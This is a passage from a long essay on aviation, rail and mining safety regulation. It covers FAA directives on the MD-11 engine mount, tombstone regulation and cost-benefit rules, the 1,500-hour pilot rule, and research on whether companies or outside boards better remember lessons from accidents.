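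The FAA normally has to consider public comments before it makes a rule. Here it used a "good cause" exception because it considered the danger too severe to wait, and took comments afterward until January 8, 2026. The order affected 167 airplanes on the American register. The agency had no firm data on what the inspections and repairs would cost, but after an engine had come off, it could ground the fleet without an estimate. Rail regulators, by contrast, had spent years comparing the costs and benefits of train control.

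The directive contains very little of the lesson. It does not mention the bearing, because investigators had not yet established the cause, and the FAA called the order an interim action. Someone who reads only this directive in 20 years will know that the airplane may not fly without approved work, but will have to consult the approved method or the NTSB's files to learn why. An explanation matters less in a legal order than in the company standards that Kletz wanted to annotate, because an owner who doesn't understand the order still has to obey it.

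The FAA approved Boeing's method in May 2026. According to Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*, airlines had to replace a structural component on each airplane before it could fly again, and FedEx planned to send the pylons to Memphis and Indianapolis for the work. UPS retired its MD-11s instead.

### What happens when the aircraft or the maker is sold

FAA rules require an owner to keep a record of every directive that applies to an aircraft. The record shows the directive's number, how the owner complied and, for repeated work, when the next inspection is due. The seller must give it to the buyer whenever the aircraft changes hands. An airline that buys a freighter from a bankrupt competitor therefore receives a list of the defects that others have found in the type, along with proof of the repairs, while buyers of chemical plants have no comparable protection.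 If an aircraft's records are missing, the buyer generally has to establish compliance again before flying it.

A merger doesn't end the obligation either. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, the MD-11's manufacturer, in 1997, but the FAA could still issue an order covering the whole MD-11 fleet in 2025 because the order applies to the airplanes. FedEx intends to keep flying them until 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). WSB-TV's *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* reports that airlines will now replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles, a practice that no longer depends on anyone remembering the Louisville crash.

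Directives also influence regulation in other countries. Under the Chicago Convention, the country responsible for an aircraft's design sends mandatory safety information to the countries where the aircraft is registered, and each decides how to act on it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025) lists the American order on the MD-11 in its own directives database. The FAA likewise issues American rules based on European safety information.

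Because airworthiness directives have legal force, they are probably the strongest form of external memory in aviation, but they depend on honest maintenance records and on the FAA deciding to issue them.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On June 12, 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged the control cables that ran through it. The pilots managed to land in Detroit, and nobody died. Ground staff had been able to close the door from the outside without fully engaging its latches. The NTSB recommended changing the locking mechanism and adding vents to relieve the pressure on the floor.

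FAA staff began preparing a directive. But John Shaffer, the head of the agency, accepted an assurance from Jackson McGowen, who ran the Douglas division of McDonnell Douglas, that the company would fix the door through service bulletins. People later called this a gentlemen's agreement. On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door minutes after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The FAA then required changes to the door.

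A directive in 1972 would have given every operator a legal duty to check the door, and every foreign regulator a reason to require the same check. The agreement removed that safeguard, though a directive might not have saved this airplane. The manufacturer's records falsely showed that workers had modified the door, and an inspector who relied on them would have missed the error.

### The MD-11 engine mount

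Two metal lugs at the back of an MD-11's engine pylon hold a steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches them to the wing. Evidence at the NTSB's hearing on May 19–20, 2026 indicated that fatigue cracks had started in a lubrication groove in the bearing's outer ring, called the race. Damage to a race can shift the load on the lugs and crack them, and at Louisville both lugs broke. The board has not yet published a probable cause, and LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* describes the investigation as continuing in November 2026.

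The board found ten earlier failures of these bearings, as Aviation Week recounts. In the first, in 2002, the race had broken in half and one lug was bent. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and the bulkhead, the larger structure behind the mount, at the next major maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing referred the case to its safety review board, which has to report such cases to the FAA. In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug on an airplane with only 6,058 cycles. Boeing's review board considered that case but concluded it was "not a safety issue", partly because it expected the second lug to hold if the first failed.

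Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended it in a service letter in May 2008. The letter discussed only one failure and did not mention the cracked lug. Boeing received three more reports within nine months and updated the letter in February 2011, again without mentioning damage to the lugs. FlightGlobal reports that the 2011 letter recommended inspecting the bearings but did not require operators to replace them, and that Boeing's review had concluded a failure would not create a "safety of flight condition". UPS assessed both letters and decided to take no action.

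McDonnell Douglas had once taken the opposite view. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB crash investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a 1980 service bulletin had described failures of the race as a safety of flight condition. Boeing's engineers may have had new analysis that justified changing the classification, or they may not have known about the bulletin. It is hard to tell which, because Boeing no longer has complete records of the failures it knew about, including its analysis of the 2002 case.

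UPS also blames the way Boeing presented the remedy. According to WSB-TV, the airline told the NTSB that Boeing had added a better inspection to the maintenance manual but never put it in the federally approved maintenance schedule. The company that maintained UPS's airplanes said UPS had asked it to check only for corrosion. UPS has an obvious interest in this argument, and Guzzetti thinks Boeing, the FAA, UPS and the maintenance company all share responsibility. The warning was also not hard to act on, since UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s after the crash and found broken races on three.

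### The manufacturer's reports and judgement

An FAA manager told the hearing that Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half concern potential safety problems, and between 50 and 100 lead to directives. The FAA probably could not investigate all 4,000 from scratch, so it relies heavily on how Boeing describes each event and how serious Boeing thinks the danger is. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that the cracked lug of 2007 never entered the reporting process. She said that if the FAA had known about it, the decision "might very well have been different".

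Relying on the manufacturer can also weaken an existing safeguard. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines wait longer before doing advanced inspections of 104 structural parts of the MD-11, including the lugs. The FAA relies heavily on the applicant's own analysis when it reviews such requests. It agreed to raise the limit from 19,900 cycles to 29,260, although a lug had already cracked at 6,058. The UPS airplane crashed at 21,043 cycles, about 1,100 cycles after this inspection would have been due under the old limit.

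Operators reported five of the ten earlier failures only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, two to both and one to neither. FedEx had told the FAA about a broken race in August 2007, a month before the maintenance company found the cracked lug. The FAA had some evidence of its own, but neither it nor Boeing had all of it until the NTSB collected the cases after the crash.

Boeing and the FAA have since changed how they handle similar events. In 2007 Boeing could add a later failure to an existing case, and its reports on the bearings produced one case covering two failures. Today it would have to open several cases, which could lead the FAA to do its own review of the problem. But the FAA can only review failures that are reported, and the most recent one before the crash, on a FedEx airplane in December 2022, was reported to neither Boeing nor the FAA.

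## The criticism that safety rules are written only after deaths

The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive for corrosion that has hurt nobody, but critics say its broader rules, on required equipment or pilot training, usually come only after people have died. They call this tombstone regulation. People often confuse this criticism with another, that a rule written after an accident fits that accident but would not prevent the next one. Because the first complaint is that regulators wait too long and the second is that lawmakers react too narrowly, a remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

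### The "tombstone agency"

Mary Schiavo, then inspector general of the Department of Transportation, made the phrase "tombstone agency" famous in June 1996, a month after ValuJet flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. She told Congress that people called the FAA this because it waited for a major loss of life before making a safety change. Barry Popik's *Tombstone Agency*, an article on the phrase's history, traces it to 1977, when James King, a member of the NTSB, used it about his own board and asked whether they had to wait for an accident. By 2007 *Time* magazine was applying it to the Food and Drug Administration.

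The criticism was accurate in the ValuJet case. A House committee report found that the NTSB had earlier asked the FAA to require smoke detectors in cargo compartments. The FAA had refused because it believed the gain in safety would not justify the cost. After the crash, the NTSB listed the lack of smoke detection and fire suppression in the cargo compartment among the reasons people died.

In *The FAA*, Lutte and Bowen tested the nickname on six accidents between 1988 and 1999 that involved American airlines and killed at least 100 people each. They counted 16 kinds of FAA activity, such as spot inspections, fines and new rules, in the year before and the year after each accident. They weighted each kind by how much a panel of pilots, inspectors, investigators and academics thought it improved safety, and combined the results into one score.

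| Accident | Where it happened | Change in the FAA's activity score |
|---|---|---|
| Pan Am 103 | Scotland | −11.5% |
| United 232 | Iowa | +29.6% |
| USAir 427 | Pennsylvania | +4.9% |
| American 965 | Colombia | −9.9% |
| ValuJet 592 | Florida | +267.6% |
| TWA 800 | Off New York | +45.2% |

Lutte and Bowen concluded that the FAA deserved its reputation. Their figures show that the agency did more after crashes at home, but any regulator that learns from accidents would do the same. The scores cannot show whether the FAA knew of a hazard and waited, which is the charge against it. They are also weak evidence about rules, since the largest increase was in maintenance spot inspections and the panel did not think new rules improved safety much. The drop after the two foreign accidents is harder for the FAA to explain, because the lessons of a crash do not depend on where it happened. The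 drop suggests that the agency was responding partly to public attention. Still, there were only two such cases, and Pan Am 103 was destroyed by a bomb, which extra maintenance inspections would not have prevented.

### Why past deaths count for more

Part of the delay comes from a legal requirement to weigh the costs and benefits of rules with a significant economic effect. President Carter ordered agencies in 1978 not to burden the economy unnecessarily, and in 1981 President Reagan required a regulation's benefits to exceed its costs. According to The Air Current, a 1993 order by President Clinton sharply increased the number of cost-benefit analyses the FAA had to carry out.

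The analysis has to put a dollar value on lives saved. The Department of Transportation uses the value of a statistical life, which it derives from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the department used in 2024.

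The cost of a safety device is fairly easy to estimate because it is roughly the price per aircraft times the number of aircraft. Estimating the benefit requires a forecast of how many people would die without the device. The FAA can base that forecast on the accident record if the hazard has already killed people, but otherwise it has to defend a guess. Michael Huerta, who headed the FAA from 2013, told The Air Current that the work is "easier when you're looking backwards or you have actual data".

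Recorders for small aircraft show how hard it can be to estimate the lives a safety rule would save. In 2013 the NTSB asked the FAA to require voice, data and image recorders on all turbine aircraft, after a helicopter crash in Missouri left investigators unable to establish key facts. The FAA put the cost at about $20,000 per aircraft and $180 million in all. It declined because it had "no way of estimating the number of lives that could be saved".

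A flight recorder, like a cockpit camera, can only help to prevent later crashes. In November 2005 a Cessna Caravan stalled with ice on its wings near Moscow, killing all eight people on board. Russia required recorders on that type, and the data showed that the published minimum speeds for flying in icing were too low. The same fault had contributed to several earlier Caravan crashes. Investigators of those crashes had no recorder data and reached incomplete conclusions. Regulators and Cessna acted promptly on the NTSB's urgent recommendations.

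Suppose the FAA accepted that recorders would prevent some crashes as deadly as the one near Moscow. Preventing one crash with eight deaths would be worth 8 × $13.7 million, or about $110 million. The $180 million cost is nearly $250 million in 2025 dollars.

| Crashes prevented | Benefit | Benefit minus a cost of $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$250 million |
| 1 | $110 million | −$140 million |
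| 2 | $219 million | −$31 million |
| 3 | $329 million | +$79 million |

An analyst who finds two such crashes in the past decade, and expects the next decade to be similar, would reject the rule. If a third Caravan crashed the following week and killed eight people, the same calculation would support the rule, even though the danger had not changed.

Actual FAA analyses are stricter. The agency reduces the benefit from each past accident according to the chance that the rule would have prevented it, so recorders with a 50 percent chance would need five crashes. It also discounts future benefits. At the 7 percent annual rate it used for its 2013 pilot rule, preventing a death ten years from now counts about half as much as preventing one today. Rules for large airliners can pass the test after fewer crashes because a single crash can kill many more people. The 110 deaths on ValuJet 592 would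 be valued at about $1.5 billion at the 2024 value. This may be one reason the FAA has been slower to extend safety requirements to small charter aircraft.

A good safety record makes new rules harder to justify because there are fewer deaths to count. Washington Monthly (1979) argued that aviation's relatively good record had become an obstacle to further improvement, and that changes usually followed a disaster, a pattern known as "blood-on-the-runway". AviationPros' *Déjà Vu 1972* quotes a later news story that made the same point about costly rules for a financially weak industry.

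### Babbitt's defense of the process

Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, defended the agency to Featherston and colleagues by pointing out that it must send its proposed rules to the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. Babbitt had met grieving families and said the delay was "not for lack of wanting to do it". He thought the process also protects the public, and "sometimes those protections slow you down".

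Featherston and colleagues also searched the letters about recommendations for which the board had rated the FAA's response unacceptable. At least 29 sets of letters mentioned cost-benefit analysis, and 90 contained the word "cost". They did not report the total searched, but their other figures imply no more than about 410 sets, so at least 7 percent mentioned the analysis and at least 22 percent mentioned cost. The word count is only a rough guide, because "cost" may appear in a letter from the board or in an unrelated remark, and the FAA may refuse a request because of its cost but give another reason. Even so, the legal test probably explains some of the FAA's refusals but not most of them.

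The test also has weaknesses unrelated to waiting for deaths. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and Brian Mannix, a former Environmental Protection Agency official, wrote in 2018 that the estimates often rest on hypothetical models and that agencies rarely check them afterward. Without such checks, the FAA cannot learn whether it usually undercounts or overcounts the benefits of safety rules.

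Congress can bypass the cost-benefit test by ordering a specific rule, as it did with train control. The FAA had proposed requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders only on new airplanes, because of the cost of refitting old ones, but in 2024 Congress required them on old airplanes too. Huerta warned that the slow rulemaking process exists partly to catch unintended consequences. The main example of what can happen without that process is the pilot qualification rule that Congress ordered in 2010.

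### The 1,500-hour rule

On the night of February 12, 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, in winter weather. Its speed fell and neither pilot noticed. The control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to stall, or lose lift. The captain should have pushed the column forward, but he pulled it back repeatedly. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

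According to The Air Current, the NTSB found that the captain had allowed a conversation unrelated to the flight while the plane was at low altitude, which made the crew slower to catch errors. Both pilots were tired, and the captain was chronically short of sleep. He also had a history of failed flight tests, some of which he had concealed from Colgan, but the company had largely overlooked his poor results in its own training.

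In the cockpit transcript, the first officer remarked on how little experience of icing she had gained in the 1,600 hours she flew before joining Colgan. The captain replied that the company had hired him with about 625. By the night of the crash, the captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, according to Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*. The Air Current suggests that the cockpit exchange may explain why a crash with two fairly experienced pilots led Congress to keep inexperienced pilots out of airline cockpits.

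In August 2010 Congress required every pilot at a scheduled airline to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which takes at least 1,500 flight hours. Captains already needed one, but a first officer could previously qualify with as few as 190 hours from some flight schools. Congress let the FAA credit academic training, and the agency set lower minimums of 750 hours for military pilots and 1,000 or 1,250 for graduates with aviation degrees. None of the 25 new recommendations the NTSB made after the 2009 Colgan Air crash concerned flight hours.

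The certificate requirement would take effect in August 2013 regardless of the FAA's conclusions. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) estimated the cost at $6.4 billion and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The credits reduced the cost to about $4.1 billion, which is more than 20 times the cost of the small-aircraft recorders that the FAA declined to require that year because it could not quantify their benefits.

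The FAA's own additions to the rule, a new training course and a requirement that first officers qualify on the specific type of aircraft, would cost $313 million and bring $577 million in safety benefits. For scheduled airlines, the benefits would only slightly exceed the costs, at $292.5 million against $280.4 million. Most of the net gain would come from charter and commuter operators.

### Evidence on flight hours and safety

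Boss and colleagues examined 50 major accidents at American airlines between 1991 and 2010. The first officer had at least 2,000 flight hours in 96 percent of them. Only two first officers had fewer than 1,500, and investigators did not cite the pilots' performance in either accident. The study found no support for the 1,500-hour minimum, but it did not establish how many low-hour first officers were flying at the time. If there were few, they would appear in few accidents even if they were much riskier.

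The FAA's analysis found four airline accidents in the previous decade, with two deaths in total, that more flight experience might have made roughly 55 percent less likely. It estimated that the rule as a whole would have made the Colgan crash about 35 percent less likely. The Pilot Source Study, a long-running academic project, looked at training records. Its 2018 edition covered nearly 10,000 regional airline pilots and found that those with 1,500 hours or fewer tended to do better in initial training than those with more. However, many of the pilots with fewer hours had military or university training, so the result may reflect the quality of their instruction. Training records also don't measure how safely pilots fly over the following years.

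Critics and supporters of the rule both have money at stake. American Action Forum's *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety* reviewed six fatal regional crashes over ten years. It attributed two to mechanical failure, one to pilots who took an empty jet to 41,000 feet for fun, and three to pilot error. Every pilot in those three crashes had well over 1,500 hours. The author, Carlos Bonilla, works with Mesa Airlines, a regional carrier that would have to pay more for pilots.

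The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, takes the opposite view. In the union article *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, Perkinson (2026) counts nearly 1,100 deaths in American airline accidents in the 20 years before the rule and reports that the fatality rate then fell by 99.8 percent. But the comparison starts in 2010, three years before the rule took effect, and ends in 2024, a month before 67 people died in the collision near Reagan National. With those deaths included, the yearly average would still have fallen by around 90 percent. The harder problem is knowing how much of the fall to credit to the 1,500-hour rule, because the same law brought new rules on fatigue, pilot records and training, and the union itself has described the certification rules as the major part of a package.

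The best argument for the minimum may be its effect on pay. The first officer on flight 3407 had earned less than $16,000 in her first year at Colgan. She was ill that night, but a pilot who called in sick away from home had to pay for her own hotel. By making qualified pilots scarce, the rule helped raise starting pay at two regional airlines from about $21 an hour in 2009 to $90 in 2022. Better-paid pilots who are hard to replace can more easily refuse to fly when tired or ill. The Air Current adds that higher pay may leave an airline less to spend on aircraft and maintenance, so the net effect on safety is uncertain.

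The requirement can also push inexperienced pilots into less regulated flying. In 2025 the Department of Transportation approved a SkyWest subsidiary that uses 30-seat jets under the rules for charter and commuter operators, which do not require first officers to have 1,500 hours. Pilots still building their hours also often work for small operators, where passengers have less protection.

### Which replies hold

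Defenders of learning from accidents argue that a good investigation exposes general faults as well as the ones behind a single crash. The Colgan evidence supports them. The NTSB's recommendations covered fatigue, training records and stall recovery, which matter to any airline. A separate rule, FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), added training in manual flying, monitoring, and recovering from stalls and other losses of control. The FAA also identified 31 airline accidents and 27 charter and commuter accidents in ten years that the improved pilot standards could have prevented.

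Even the regional airlines accept much of this. Their trade association, RAA, told senators that it supported the training and the aircraft-specific qualification but complained that the rule had unintended consequences. The usual complaint about rules written after accidents applies better to what Congress added than to what the investigators found. The second criticism applies to the 1,500-hour minimum, which did not fit even the accident that prompted it.

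Another reply is that reform is politically possible only after a crash. This is largely true of expensive rules. The FAA said its 2013 pilot rule at least partly addressed a 1996 NTSB recommendation on training crews to handle sudden losses of control. Getting even that rule took the Colgan crash, a campaign by the victims' families and an act of Congress. But rules made this way also reflect whatever the public is most upset about. The families had read that the captain joined Colgan with 625 flight hours, and a minimum number of hours is much easier to demand than a better training course.

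Few politicians want to loosen a rule written after a disaster. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its academy qualify as airline pilots with 750 flight hours instead of the usual 1,500, and the agency refused. Bryan Bedford, then Republic's chief executive, became head of the FAA in July 2025 and told senators that December that he fully supported the rule alongside structured training. He may have been persuaded on the merits, but an FAA administrator who proposed a lower minimum would have to explain it to the families of those killed on Colgan Air flight 3407, the crash that led to the rule.

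Regulators also reply that they no longer rely on accidents alone. The 2010 law required the FAA to make scheduled airlines adopt safety management systems, under which an airline looks for hazards in its own operations, judges how serious they are, acts on them and checks whether the action worked. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, does similar work for the whole industry. Its members study accident and incident data and agree on safety improvements to make voluntarily, which avoids the cost-benefit test for new rules. Its work covers many of the same years as the fall in deaths that ALPA attributes to pilot certification, so neither can be credited with the whole improvement.

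This reply is only partly right. The FAA can issue directives before anyone dies when it finds a defect in a particular design, and the newer methods extend this to problems in how people work. But the collision near Reagan National happened after all of these measures were in place. PSA Airlines had a safety management system, and the FAA had years of data on close encounters, yet neither recognized the danger from helicopters.

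Even when a hazard is found early, regulators must also show that a mandatory remedy is worth its cost. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to count, as a benefit of recorders, the safety improvements possible only with their data. The FAA did not attempt this for another six years. After several more fatal accidents, it agreed in 2019 to study recorders for small aircraft, and in 2025 a committee of government and industry representatives was still debating them.

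## Whether outside bodies remember better than companies

A fair test would take a failure that both the company and an outside body had written up, then check ten or twenty years later what was left of each record and of the changes that followed. Almost no study does this. Companies rarely let outsiders read their accident files, and Kletz could compare ICI's old accidents with its newer ones only because he worked there. Company memory and outside memory are also hard to separate. A railroad that rewrites its rulebook after reading a board's report then has its own record of the lesson, and nobody can say how long it would have remembered without the board.

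Researchers have usually inferred that a company learned from its own or other companies' failures if it had fewer accidents afterward. A drop in accidents can show that a lesson had some effect, but it seldom shows who remembered it.

### Accidents at airlines, railroads and coal mines

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 American commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997. They took the airlines' 1,346 accidents and incidents from the NTSB's database, sorted the causes into 23 categories, and compared each airline's rate of events per 100,000 departures with its record over the previous three years. Airlines with more past events tended to have lower rates afterward, and the rate fell further if the causes of those events were varied.

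Airlines that flew only a few kinds of aircraft benefited from the variety in their own accidents. Airlines with mixed fleets, especially the largest carriers, did not, but their accident rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles. Haunschild and Sullivan interpreted this decline as a sign that these airlines learned from outside the company. They suggested that large carriers have staff who analyze industry data, and that the FAA puts more pressure on them.

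Miles flown are a loose measure of other airlines' lessons. They rise every year, so better engines and new regulations would produce the same result, as the study acknowledges. If the interpretation is right, the outside record most helped the largest carriers, which needed it least. They had 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, against 8.78 for medium-sized regional airlines. Every airline could read the NTSB's reports, but a small one may have had no one assigned to read them.

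The study most relevant to investigation boards concerns American freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, distinguished four ways in which a railroad might learn from failure:

- It analyzes its own accidents.
- It copies what other railroads did after theirs.
- It adopts recommendations that an outside agency made after investigating a particular accident.
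- It obeys rules that followed from an outside agency's analysis of accidents across the industry.

One study of railroads found that they learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, and that these lessons reached them through outside recommendations and regulation. Recommendations had more effect than analyses, which suggests that a request for a specific change is more useful to a railroad than an explanation alone. The study concluded that outside "repositories of experience are key enablers of learning from failure".

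In an earlier study of the largest freight railroads over the same years, *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) found that a railroad learned mainly from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aimed for. When the rate moved away from that level, the railroad learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. A company that is satisfied with its results may therefore leave an outside record unused for years.

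Coal mining provides the clearest measurement of forgetting. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. A summary from Madsen's university, BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*, reports that the data covered 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines. After a fatal accident, another at the same mine was about 85 percent less likely over the next two years. The protection then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. Minor accidents made a fatal one 7 percent less likely for a year.

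Madsen's data could not show why mines forgot, but he pointed to staff turnover of 37 percent a year. At that rate, if people left at random, only about a tenth of the miners present at an accident would still work there five years later. New recruits probably leave sooner than veterans, so the real share would be higher.

A fatal accident also made one at any other American mine 2.5 to 3 percent less likely. The effect strengthened after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation, and then tapered off. It is much smaller than 85 percent, but it applies to every mine in the country. The sample contained about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 percent reduction would prevent about one a year. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so cutting its risk by 85 percent for two years prevents less than a hundredth of an accident. At a mine ten times as dangerous,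 the same cut would prevent less than a tenth of an accident.

The national estimate seems almost too large, since it would mean that each fatal accident prevents about one other a year, and it may include improvements unrelated to the accidents. Still, the comparison explains how Madsen could find strong learning inside the mine that had the accident while most of the benefit to the industry came at other mines, which, unlike that mine, needed someone to tell them about the accident.

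### Learning that appears in random data

These studies share a statistical problem. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. They then applied a common method that predicts failure from the numbers of past successes and failures. Although the simulated data contained no learning, the method estimated that each past failure reduced the chance of another by about three percentage points, three times the actual risk.

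Between two failures, the count of past failures stays the same while the count of successes rises, and the stretch always ends in a failure. The method therefore makes accumulated successes look dangerous, and compensates by making accumulated failures look protective. The usual test for chance results was also flawed, wrongly reporting an effect in nearly half of the simulations when it should have done so in 5 percent. When Bennett and Snyder applied a better method to liver transplants, looking at how each outcome affected the next few operations, they found little sign that surgeons learned from failure.

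They listed the airline study and the 2007 railroad study among several that used similar models, but did not rerun them. The problem probably affects the airline study less, because it counted only the previous three years' events and gave the older ones less weight. The railroad study used totals of past experience, which is closer to the method that failed. Dahlin and Baum's later work covers the same industry and years, so it may have the same weakness. Railroad safety was also improving for other reasons, including better training of engineers, so anything that grew steadily over those years could look like a cause.

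The finding that companies learn from others' failures is plausible but uncertain, and the evidence that outside bodies carry the lessons comes mainly from one industry. None of these studies compares a company's record of an accident with the investigation board's.

### What recipients do with recommendations

Another study, *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations* (Cedergren, 2013), examined 105 railway recommendations that Sweden's accident investigation board made between 2004 and 2011. Cedergren classified what the rail safety regulator reported back to the board about six months after each investigation.

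| Regulator's report | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Action complete | 13 | 12% |
| Action begun | 45 | 43% |
| Action planned but not begun | 28 | 27% |
| No action: outside the recipient's role or powers | 9 | 9% |
| No action: irrelevant or unnecessary | 10 | 10% |

A second reader who classified 63 of the replies agreed with him in 97 percent of cases. The 12 percent is not comparable with the NTSB's acceptance rate, because six months is a short time to change a railway and the NTSB counts closed cases that may have taken years. The study also did not judge whether the actions worked. The 18 percent that led to nothing are more informative, because the regulator had described nearly every recommendation as "considered", including those it did not intend to act on.

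Cedergren interviewed 14 people from the board, the regulator, the company in charge of the tracks and the train operators to find out why. The regulator said some recommendations asked for things it had no authority to do. One of its staff told him, "We must never go outside of the mandate we have in laws and regulations". The regulator also rejected recommendations that seemed unconnected to the cause of the accident. After a train rolled away because staff did not know the track sloped and had not secured the carriages, the board asked the regulator to make sure operators' safety systems checked their staff's competence. The regulator answered that it already did this whenever it certified an operator, and it saw nothing in the report to show how its own work had contributed to the accident.

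One of the board's investigators complained that asking an operator whether everything was fine, and accepting the answer, did not count as inspection. But someone at a small train company pointed out that the regulator had about 40 people working on railways, perhaps ten of them on infrastructure, to supervise an organization with 6,000 employees. A recommendation for closer inspection may fail because the recipient lacks the staff to carry it out.

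In Sweden, the regulator declined to improve the outside record. After a 2014 investigation, the Swedish Transport Agency told the investigation board (SHK) that a database of accidents and incidents for the whole rail sector would cost a lot and might not bring good economic benefits. The agency preferred good information systems inside each organization. SHK replied that reported data were still not reliable enough and judged that the agency had not implemented its recommendation.

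Even a completed recommendation may not remove the danger. A presentation to the International Railway Safety Council (2017) asked what it means to "close" one. Closing one could mean that the recipient did what the board asked, that the risk is now under sufficient control, or only that the regulator plans no further action. European law does not require anyone to close recommendations, and the presentation warned that the underlying problem may remain. A board's files can therefore preserve the wording of a lesson while giving a misleading impression of whether the railway is safer.

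### Four decades of advice on worn rail

The closest thing to a fair test may be a case in which the board, the regulator and the company each knew part of the same lesson. In 1980 a train carrying vinyl chloride, a flammable and cancer-causing gas, derailed at Muldraugh, Kentucky, partly because the rail was badly worn. Four crew members were injured and about 6,500 people had to leave the area. The NTSB asked for a limit on how much a rail may wear before the railroad has to replace it. The rail regulator, the FRA, did not set one, even after a study it sponsored found in 1998 that limits would improve safety.

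Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters at the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, connected these events to the September 2021 derailment of Amtrak's Empire Builder at Joplin, Montana. The derailment killed three passengers and injured 49 people. The NTSB blamed worn rail and other defects in track owned by BNSF Railway. It found that the limits it had recommended in the 1980s would have required BNSF to replace the rail.

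BNSF had some knowledge of the track's condition. An inspector drove over the site two days before the accident and noted irregularities, but he did not get out to look, and his notes did not show how serious the problem was. The company had given him little time to check, as he worked 16 hours that day to cover 127 miles of track. Nobody had reported a walking inspection there for nearly a year.

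In this case the outside bodies kept the lesson better than the company did. After 40 years, the NTSB could still find its recommendation and match it to a particular piece of rail. It repeated the recommendation in July 2023. The FRA promised a month later to consider it, but as of December 2025 the board's website showed no further response. Keeping the lesson did not prevent three deaths on a rail that would have been removed if the recommendation had been followed.

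The rest of the FRA's record is similar. Murphy and colleagues counted 81 recommendations that the NTSB sent it from 2015 through 2024. The FRA had fully implemented five, the lowest rate of any regulator in the Department of Transportation. The count makes the FRA look somewhat worse than it is, since it had little time to implement recommendations from 2023 or 2024. The agency said it was acting, or planning to act, on more than 70 percent of its 102 open recommendations, and considered the rest infeasible or already covered by its rules.

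Another lesson became a rule, but only after Congress ordered one, which it has not done for worn rail. In 2004 a Union Pacific engineer who had slept for less than two hours ran past a signal at Macdona, Texas, and hit another train. Chlorine from a ruptured tank car killed the conductor and two residents. In 2006 the NTSB asked the FRA to regulate crews' schedules more closely, without result. Two years later Congress ordered the FRA to issue a rule by late 2012 requiring railroads to have plans for managing fatigue. The FRA issued it in 2022 and finished reviewing the plans in 2025.

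### Challenger and Columbia

The NTSB could repeat its advice on rail because it still existed when the Empire Builder derailed. Governments sometimes appoint a one-off commission instead, as the US did after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Official investigations attributed both disasters largely to organizational failures, and BYU News cites them as a reason some researchers doubt that organizations learn from disasters.

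NASA still had the report on Challenger, and it had not changed owners or gone out of business. Kletz's explanation therefore fits NASA less well than it fits ICI, where nobody remembered the earlier accident. A temporary commission can record a lesson thoroughly, but it has no staff ten years later to check whether managers still follow its advice. A permanent board with authority over NASA might have noticed the relapse, though the FRA's treatment of the rail-wear recommendation suggests that noticing might not have stopped it. Two accidents at one agency are also too few to show that permanent boards do better.

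### Knowledge that does not reach the report

Companies hold knowledge that boards find difficult to collect. An executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents at his airline within a year. A pilot had taken off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew had left covers off the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The causes looked unrelated until the airline examined them together and saw that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because the company prized on-time departures. Separate reports on a de-icing error and a maintenance error could easily have missed this.

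Outside investigators often miss organizational causes. Cedergren and Petersen, in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, compared two years of railway reports from the national boards of three Scandinavian countries. The reports concentrated on equipment, physical events and individuals' actions, and paid much less attention to how organizations worked. Swedish investigators told Cedergren that they could point to a problem but did not believe they "know best what should be done". Hiring people from the industry would help, but some of those he interviewed worried that former railway staff would bring their old employer's way of thinking with them.

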